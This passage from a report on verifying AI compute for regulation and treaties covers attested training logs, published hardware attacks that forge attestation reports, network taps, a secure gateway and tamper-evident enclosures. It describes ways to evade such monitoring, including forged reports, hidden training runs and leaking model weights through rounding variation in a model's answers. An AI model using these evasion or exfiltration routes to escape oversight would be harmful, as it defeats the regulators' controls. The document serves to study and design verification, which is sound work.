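1. In reply to the verifier's random number, the processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and each accelerator signs one on its own firmware and settings.
2. The verifier checks the signatures against certificates from Intel or AMD and from Nvidia.
3. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values. For the accelerators, these come from Nvidia. For the virtual machine, anyone who has the approved system image can compute the expected value, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists an open-source tool for this.
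4. If everything matches, the verifier accepts the machine and can send it secrets, such as the key to encrypted model weights.

### One accelerator, eight accelerators, many servers

Nvidia's first version of confidential computing for the H100 protected one accelerator per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight accelerators in a server and the four switch chips that connect them.

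| Accelerators | Largest protected group | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Eight, with four switches | Not encrypted |
| B200 and B300 | Eight | Encrypted |

Nvidia left the links between H100s unencrypted to improve performance, so someone who attached probes to the board could read model weights as they passed between chips. This is a bigger problem for protecting secrets than for recording work. According to the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt this traffic at close to full speed. Software support came later than the chips, but a user in the thread confirmed that eight-accelerator B200 systems were working. Nvidia also lists its newest platform, Rubin, as supported.

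Nvidia requires every accelerator in a host to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. This would help a regulator, because an operator following the supported set-up cannot put only four of a host's eight accelerators in confidential mode and use the other four for unrecorded work.

The processor requirement is a bigger obstacle for existing servers. Nvidia supports AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's fifth- and sixth-generation Xeons. Nvidia's own flagship server from that period, the DGX H100, has fourth-generation Xeons, which are not supported. Fifth-generation chips fit the same socket, so some owners could upgrade if the server maker supports it, but a cluster of 128 servers would need 256 new processors. Protected PCIe also needs accelerator firmware 1.7.0 or later, and a careful verifier would insist on 1.8.0 because of the debugging flaw in versions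 up to 1.7.1.

Large training runs need many servers, but Nvidia's documented configurations for confidential computing cover only one. Its 2026 software releases added the B300, still only as a single accelerator or a group within one server. A set of 128 protected virtual machines could encrypt their traffic in software and work on one job, but this is slow because network cards lose their usual direct access to accelerator memory. Petrie and Aarne suggested in April 2025 that Nvidia might have to change this to support efficient work across servers.

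A rough calculation shows the cost. A DGX H100 has eight 400-gigabit network links for training traffic, which together carry 400 gigabytes a second. If one processor core encrypts 4 gigabytes a second, keeping the links full would take

`400 ÷ 4 = 100 cores`

out of the 112 in the machine. A training run that communicates less would lose less. As of December 2026, protected jobs that fit in one server are practical, and frontier training across thousands of H100s at normal speed probably isn't.

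### A signed record of a training run

Suppose a developer declares a training run on 128 servers with eight H100s each. The servers have supported processors, and the developer accepts the slower network. The model has 200 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens (word fragments). For an ordinary dense model, the number of operations is about six times the parameters times the tokens:

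`6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24`

This is 12% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the accelerators average 40% of their peak speed, the run takes 34 days.

Every server starts the same approved image, which contains the training program and a logging program. The virtual machines check each other's reports before exchanging data. One of them creates a log key in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public half into the 64 free bytes of its processor report, which ties the key to the approved image. Once an hour it writes an entry:

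`record n = (step, hash of code, hash of data used, hash of checkpoint, hash of record n−1)`
`entry n = record n, Sign(log key; record n)`

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. Chaining the records makes later changes detectable, as with audit logs on an encrypted drive. The logging takes little compute. At two bytes each, the weights take up 400 gigabytes, or about 3 gigabytes per server, which a core hashing a gigabyte a second would process in about three seconds.

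A valid signature proves that whoever holds the log key approved those hashes in that order. The processor's report shows that the key came from a virtual machine that started from the approved image on a genuine Intel or AMD chip. If the hardware is sound, the image never exports the key, and the image logs only what it runs, the hashes describe the real run. The auditor therefore has to inspect the image, which should be small and refuse remote logins. The launch measurement covers only the starting state, so it would not change if an operator later broke in through a software flaw.

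A hash identifies a file but doesn't reveal its contents. To learn whether the data included something forbidden, the auditor must either inspect the files or have an approved program examine them inside the protected area and release only the result.

The auditor can also re-run part of the training. The 34 days produce about 820 hourly segments. The auditor picks some at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the logged data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Results can differ slightly between runs because of rounding, so the developer has to fix the order of calculations or the auditor has to allow a tolerance. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, re-running *r* of them finds at least one with probability

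`1 − (1 − f)^r`

By re-running 30 segments, which takes under 4% of the original computing, the auditor would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsified a tenth of the log, but only a 26% chance if the developer falsified 1%. Raising the 26% chance to 95% would take about 300 segments, more than a third of the run. Re-running does not depend on Intel's or AMD's keys, so it still works if someone has forged the hardware reports.

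### Work outside the record

A perfect log of the declared run contains no information about other runs. The developer could train a second model in another building, or restart the same servers with confidential mode off after the declared run ends, and this undeclared work would produce no report. An administrator sets that mode, and the accelerators work normally without it.

A regulator could ask the developer to account for each registered accelerator's time. In a 90-day quarter, the declared run fills 34 days and leaves 56. At the same 40% of peak speed, the cluster could perform

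`1,024 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (56 × 86,400) ≈ 2 × 10^24`

operations in the remaining time, which is more than the declared run used. The developer would have to cover that gap with other signed logs or show from the electricity meter that the machines were idle. Complete coverage would mean running research, customer work and failed experiments in protected mode too, and it would still miss accelerators that the regulator does not know about.

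Petrie and Aarne suggest making the accounting binding by issuing new operating licences only after auditors receive evidence that earlier use followed the rules. This would give developers a strong reason to log everything, but it needs licensing firmware that nobody has built.

### Systems in use and their cost

Petrie and Aarne reported that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on software that runs in protected environments and produces credible records of how a model was trained. EQTY Lab calls its system Verifiable Compute. Attested services for running models are further along. Phala Network's dstack lets developers run ordinary software packages in TDX virtual machines, and Meta uses confidential computing in Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

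In Nvidia's measurements on Blackwell chips, inference (running a finished model) with confidential computing turned on reached at best 98% of its normal speed. Inference within one server also avoids the network problem, so this result is weak evidence of how fast a training run on 128 servers would be.

Testing a finished model is therefore a better immediate use of confidential computing than recording its training. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the auditor supplies secret test questions, and both approve the program that runs the test. The virtual machine releases a signed score, and neither side sees the other's material. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 400 gigabytes of weights in the example, so the test fits in one protected server. The signature would show which weights the auditor tested, and the regulator could compare their hash with that of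 the final checkpoint in the training log. Confirming that the developer's public product uses the same weights would require a separate check.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

All of this depends on the processor's reports, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly shown that someone who can open the server can defeat them. Four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

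The 2025 attacks exploit a compromise in the design. Earlier protected areas on Intel's PC chips were small and had strong safeguards. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up some of these safeguards to cover up to a terabyte of server memory. The same data at the same address now always encrypts to the same result, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a major root cause of the attacks. The processor also cannot tell whether the data it reads back is current.

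| Attack | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the attestation key for SGX, Intel's older protection technology, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel's certification key from a fully updated machine and forged TDX reports; took signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
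| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts | Read protected TDX memory and forged launch measurements |

The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The Battering RAM figures come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of that work took place, and Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. The costs exclude the skilled work of developing the attacks. That work is now a smaller barrier for DDRop, because De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) published their board designs and firmware in *DDRop*.

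TEE.fail is the most damaging attack for signed training records. Chuang and colleagues could sign a TDX report with any contents, on any computer, and so present an unprotected program as an approved one. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running accelerator work with no protection, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine report from an accelerator in a different computer as if it came from their own, and the forged processor report made the combination look valid. A forger would therefore need access to one genuine protected accelerator somewhere, which a cloud company might rent out by the hour.

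DDRop changes what the processor signs without compromising the keys. An operator can use it to give their own virtual machine the launch measurement of an approved one, and the processor then issues a valid report for it. In the training example, this virtual machine could attach real accelerators, create a log key and sign a log of work it never did.

Checks on where an attestation report came from are weak even without hardware attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could redirect such a connection from the machine that passed the check to another machine. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. An auditor faces the same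 problem, because a report identifies the software but does not show where the machine is.

AMD's processors have also been vulnerable to attacks that need no physical access. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious operator read protected memory and forge reports with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued firmware updates. In September *Mior* (2026) described another software attack with similar results.

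A verifier can normally deal with such flaws by rejecting reports from old firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that undermines this remedy on AMD's Milan processors by extracting the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Each firmware version has its own key, but anyone with the seed can compute all of them and sign reports that appear to come from a fully updated machine. Updates cannot change the seed because it is fused into the chip. Nvidia supports four processor families for confidential computing, including Milan, and each of the other three is vulnerable to at least one of these attacks.

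### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but they say physical attacks are outside the protection they promise for these products. Intel decided not to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it kept this position after the next attack, according to its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, although that attack had a more limited effect on AMD's processors.

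According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current chips. Intel does recommend a stronger memory setting, available on its fifth- and sixth-generation Xeons, against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this setting would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. The setting therefore helps cloud customers but is almost useless to a regulator, because the regulated operator owns the virtual machine.

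Intel advises anyone relying on a report to know how well the machine is physically protected. This makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since the cloud company guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. A regulator cannot rely on physical security in the same way when the guards work for the company it is investigating.

### Registered processors, seals and inspections

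Several proposals add evidence about where a processor is and who looks after it. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in places known to be secure. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, and Intel says owners can identify the platform certificates they hold. For governance, someone other than the operator should vouch for the machines, such as an inspector who recorded each processor's certificate during installation.

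Without such a list, sealing the cluster would achieve little. One key from a second-hand server in another building would be enough to forge reports for all 128 machines, and inspectors at the declared site would find nothing wrong. With a list, a forger needs the keys of the registered processors. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, 128 servers would take

`128 × 45 minutes = 96 hours`

plus the time to open each machine and fit the board. That is affordable for any company that owns $35 million of accelerators, but the tampering now has to happen on machines that inspectors can visit.

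Inspectors can't rely on finding the interposer, because DDRop's board takes minutes to install, KU Leuven's researchers say that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and an extracted key stays useful after the attacker removes the equipment. They also need a tamper-evident enclosure around the processor and memory, so that a broken seal shows that someone opened it, even months earlier. If they check 20 of the 128 servers at random, they have a 16% chance of finding a single opened enclosure, but a 90% chance of finding at least one if the operator opened 13. Random checks would therefore make large-scale forgery risky but could miss a small one. AMD has similarly suggested tamper-responsive enclosures for high-risk uses of older programmable chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

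For a company under domestic law, this combination is fairly strong. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past work, because an operator could not secretly tamper with many devices. Such a company would find it easier to leave a run out of the record, so the regulator should put more effort into accounting for every accelerator's time than into perfecting the signatures.

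A smuggler sends no reports, and the attacks on them change nothing.

A state that cheats on a treaty has the strongest reason to forge records. It can employ experts, control the building, and alter machines before inspectors first see them. Seals would have to go on early, ideally at the factory, and inspectors would need to return at short notice. Other parties to the treaty may also distrust the reports because the companies that control the certificates, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. SC Media notes that researchers and Germany's cybersecurity agency already question whether confidential computing can give Europe real independence. Re-running sampled segments on jointly inspected machines would reduce dependence on these companies.

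A state that openly leaves the treaty can break the seals and turn off confidential mode, and its accelerators will then run slightly faster.

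## Adding devices to existing servers

Confidential computing relies on processors that the operator owns and can open. A regulator could instead attach separate equipment to servers already in service to check what the servers do. Installing devices takes longer than updating firmware, but it avoids waiting years for a new generation of accelerators to replace the existing ones.

### The flexHEG idea

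The most detailed proposal of this kind is flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor and an enclosure. The processor is a small general-purpose chip between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the data passing in either direction. The enclosure surrounds both chips and keeps the owner from bypassing the processor.

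The guarantee processor would check a claim locally and sign the result. It could certify that a developer used fewer than 10^25 operations to train a model, while keeping the code, the data and the exact count secret. It could also enforce a rule by blocking the accelerator, for example if the owner went three months without installing a firmware update. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner alone or a group of states could change the rules.

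*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why separate hardware might check AI workloads better than the accelerator itself. When one chip both runs and checks the work, better security can slow the chip or delay its release, and a design flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. A separate guarantee processor can be much simpler, and its designers can publish every detail. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip, so that it could recalculate random pieces of the accelerator's arithmetic. Auditors could look for backdoors by scanning randomly chosen guarantee processors and comparing them with the published design.

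### A card in a spare slot or on the network

The easiest place to add a guarantee processor is a spare PCIe slot. The trays of Nvidia's NVL72 rack have eight slots for drives, and operators may not use them all. Like a replacement management card, a card in a spare slot might be able to read the accelerators' memory directly, but an attacker might feed it false readings.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace or reprogram the network card so that it acts as an interlock, a device that all the data must pass through. Recent network cards handle 800 gigabits a second and contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Operators can also swap them, as Amazon is doing by putting its own cards in NVL72 racks. An interlock needs little information about the accelerator's internal design, so a third party could build one with less help from Nvidia.

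With such cards, a regulator could control which servers work together. The operator would declare the group, and each card would encrypt its traffic with a fresh key and give that key only to approved cards. The cards could also count the computation behind a result:

1. After a power cycle, each card starts a count at zero for the accelerators it serves.
2. Whenever it sends data, it attaches a list of all the counts it has.
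3. The receiving card adds any new entries to its own list and updates older ones to the higher number.
4. The sum of the list is the most computation that could have contributed to the data.

Suppose server A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to server B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each server kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A list that records each server's operations separately gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the traffic.

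A developer could try to reset the operation count by bringing in a half-trained model as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would admit large amounts of outside data only after an audit or a long delay. If the limit were 10^26 operations and the delay three months, reaching 10^27 by resetting the count would take at least 30 months.

These cards would monitor network traffic, which reveals whether 128 servers are training one model or running 128 unrelated jobs. Boot checks and BMCs cannot provide this evidence, because a TPM quote covers the software a server started and a BMC reports parts and power.

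A network card does not carry the traffic among the eight accelerators inside a server, so a job that fits in one server could go uncounted. This hardly matters for H100s, because eight of them running at 40% of peak speed would need about 100 years to reach 10^25 operations. It matters more for an NVL72, which links 72 faster chips without using the network cards.

The count could also be inaccurate, because the cards would have to take the number of operations from the accelerator's performance counters, the code it runs or its power use, and an owner might tamper with any of these. Large cloud companies would have a practical objection too, since they already use their own network hardware and changing it would be costly.

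### Power sensors and compute accounting

Petrie and Aarne report that a flexHEG prototype already takes high-resolution power measurements, but they give no results. The prototype's builders do not appear to have published any either, so there is no evidence yet of how well it identifies a workload.

Similar sensors exist for other purposes. LIACS, the computer science institute of Leiden University, describes PowerSensor3, an open-source device that intercepts a machine's supply cables to measure the current. Measuring a single graphics card was harder than measuring a whole computer because the card also draws power through its slot, so the researchers had to modify the connecting hardware. The H100s in an eight-chip server draw power through a shared board, so a regulator might have to settle for one sensor per server.

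A fast sensor could pick up patterns that ordinary BMC readings miss. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that in large training runs, thousands of accelerators compute, pause to exchange results and compute again, so their power use can jump up and down like a square wave. These swings make the building's power supply harder to manage, so operators have good reason to smooth them out. An operator could therefore hide the clearest sign of training and plausibly say it was only managing power.

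Baker and colleagues would use power sensors for compute accounting, which means comparing the computation a cluster could have done with the amount its declared jobs account for. This is difficult because outsiders don't know how efficiently a job ran. Utilisation, the share of an accelerator's peak speed that a job achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%.

The declared run from the confidential computing example shows how much this matters. It used 1.2 × 10^24 operations on 1,024 H100s. The time it should have taken is

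`time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)`

which gives 34 days at 40% utilisation and 23 days at 60%. If the regulator assumes 60% and the developer honestly achieved 40%, 11 days of normal work look suspicious. If the regulator assumes 40% and the developer secretly achieved 60%, the developer has 11 days to spare. That is enough for another 6 × 10^23 operations, half as much as the declared run.

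Power readings could narrow the range, because a more efficient method might also change the power pattern. They would not give an exact answer, since the energy per operation varies with the job and even with the building's temperature. An operator could also claim to have run the same job more often than it did, so the regulator would have to check for duplicates. Baker and colleagues conclude that devices outside the chip suit rules that still work when a fairly small share of computation goes undeclared. Such devices become less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing.

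### Network taps and one 800-gigabit link

A network tap copies the data on a cable and, unlike an interlock, does not need to block or encrypt anything. Taps on the links between accelerators would record the most data, but those links are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Taps on the cables between servers, which carry around 100 gigabytes per second, are much more practical, but they miss data that stays inside a server.

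Even one of these slower links carries too much data to store. A full 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. In one direction, that makes

`100 GB × 86,400 seconds = 8,640 TB a day`

A random 0.1% sample would take up 8.64 terabytes, and a single hard drive could keep up with it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the price of a 28-terabyte drive at about €500, so the cost of storage is

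`8.64 ÷ 28 × €500 ≈ €154 a day`

compared with about €154,000 for the full record. For the 128-server cluster, whose training links could together send 51,200 gigabytes a second, the sample would cost about €79,000 a day, or €2.7 million over 34 days if the links were always full. That is noticeable even beside $35 million of accelerators, so a regulator would probably sample less or reuse the drives.

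A 0.1% sample is enough to catch large transfers. If the tap picks one-megabyte blocks at random and the operator cannot predict which, a hidden transfer of 1 gigabyte has a 63% chance of leaving at least one block in the sample. At 10 gigabytes, the chance is over 99.99%. The 400 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would leave about 400 blocks in the sample.

Recognising those blocks as part of a forbidden job is much harder. Baker and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the tap also records the small programs sent to the accelerators. The regulator re-runs some of them on separate, secured computers and checks whether the recorded traffic fits the declared job. They call this last step an unsolved problem. A tap that could also send data might run a simpler test, filling most of a cluster's memory with random data and then requesting it back. If the cluster returned all of it,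 little memory would be left for a hidden job at that moment.

Encryption is another obstacle. If servers encrypt the traffic between them, the tap records only unreadable data unless the operator discloses the keys, at least to computers whose connections the operator controls.

A tap could also keep a hash of every block instead of a sample of the data. At 32 bytes per megabyte, the hashes for one link would total only about 276 gigabytes a day. The operator would then have to store the full 8,640 terabytes of daily traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly. This is impractical for traffic between servers, but much less so for the smaller amount that leaves the building.

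### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a Secure Gateway Device, which would record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. It is intended for international agreements, in which the operator might suspect that the inspectors' hardware is being used to spy, and the inspectors might suspect that the operator's hardware reports false data. Each side therefore supplies some of the parts and can monitor what the other side's parts send out.

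The gateway has four main components:

- The warden rewrites parts of each network packet that could contain a hidden message, such as port numbers, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
- A pair of random number generators, one from each side, supplies the replacement values. Each side commits to its number before either reveals it, so neither can choose the combined result.
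- The hash processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
- Passive optical splitters copy the light in a fibre, so that each side can check what the other's equipment sends. A splitter runs no code that anyone could alter.

The operator also controls a device that re-times the hashes, in case the hash processor uses their timing to leak information. The inspectors keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The operator, who keeps the data, must then send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much data had passed.

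The hashes could leak information. If each hash covered a single word fragment from a chatbot's answer, the inspectors could identify the fragment by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 possible fragments and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore hash at least ten fragments, or a hundred packets, together.

The data rates look manageable. For 100,000 accelerators of the H100's generation, all answering customers' requests, outgoing traffic is estimated at 40 gigabytes a second, most of it formatting around each word fragment. The operator would need to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. These estimates use pessimistic assumptions, so a real system could need far less.

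Nobody has built the gateway. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, and the example data centre would need roughly 8,000 times that speed. But other researchers have built wardens for 100-gigabit links, and stock exchanges use comparable equipment to timestamp trades. The main uncertainty is whether the combination would withstand a determined attacker.

The worst remaining leak is through the model's answers, which can vary slightly between runs because of rounding. An operator could use this variation to encode about 0.1 bits per word fragment. With 200,000 accelerators, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent systems that do this with little loss of speed.

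The gateway limits what can leave through the cables, but a hidden training run could still take place inside. The operator could then use the model within the building, or an employee could carry it out on a drive. The design assumes that someone guards the other ways out, which would mean searching people at the door and checking for hidden radio transmitters. The team is also working on taps for the data centre's internal network.

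### Seals, self-disabling boxes and the size of the enclosure

An owner who can remove a guarantee processor can ignore it, so every device in this section needs physical protection. A tamper-evident enclosure needs only seals and cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals turned out to be vulnerable, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that an operator could defeat seals on a large fraction of a data centre's machines undetected.

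Evidence of tampering does not stop an owner who no longer cares about inspections, so Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that destroy the accelerator when someone breaks in. A conductive mesh in the enclosure wall changes its electrical properties if cut, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. To destroy the chip, a large capacitor could send a damaging voltage through it, and this could be added to existing hardware. Another option, spreading thousands of one-time fuses across the chip, would require a new design.

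A false alarm would be expensive, since it could destroy all the accelerators in a server. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely and disable a whole fleet with one stolen credential.

The enclosure could surround one accelerator card, a server tray or a whole rack. Larger boxes are quicker to design because they need less adaptation to each chip, but they also need opening more often. The American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced about 0.45% of its accelerators a year. At that rate:

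| Enclosure | Accelerators inside | Chance of at least one replacement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single card | 1 | 0.45% |
| Eight-chip server | 8 | 3.5% |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 28% |

Fans, drives and power supplies fail too, so the real figures for servers and racks would be higher. Operators could include spare accelerators and leave broken ones inside. Otherwise, inspectors would have to supervise repairs to stop operators from using them as cover for tampering. An attacker who breaks into a larger box also gets more accelerators.

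Heat is also a problem, because a Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts and would overheat in an airtight box. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. The best enclosures on sale protect much smaller security devices. In April 2025 only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US standard for such devices. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

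### Readiness and cost

Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor, accurate logging of computations, and automatic checks on the logs. Their estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. They expect deployment within two to four years if the devices are easy to fit to existing systems. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until accelerator makers include the technology.

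They hoped to have devices ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies were planning. On their timeline, a project starting now would finish between late 2028 and late 2030. Replacing old accelerators with new ones would take longer, 3.7 to 7.9 years by their estimate, although the two ranges overlap.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then take over production. The essay shares an author with the flexHEG reports, so it does not independently confirm the other estimates.

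The gateway would cost less to try. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration with one server for the operator and another for the inspectors to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Security testing would cost extra, and they want specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

Petrie and colleagues say seals, cameras and a modified network card could come first, with stronger enclosures later. Manufacturing the devices is a bigger obstacle than building a prototype. Baker and colleagues think precise accounting might need a sensor or tap for every data-centre accelerator, which would mean millions of devices. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

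### Clusters without any devices

Like a signed training record, taps and seals on 128 declared servers reveal nothing about 128 others in a different building.

To close that gap, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Existing chips are harder to track because inspectors would have to find out where they are and who owns them, and millions have no traceable owner.

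Satellite images and supplier records can lead inspectors to suspicious buildings, but developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. Employees may be a better source of leads. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might report a secret project. They warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed for such a project, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.
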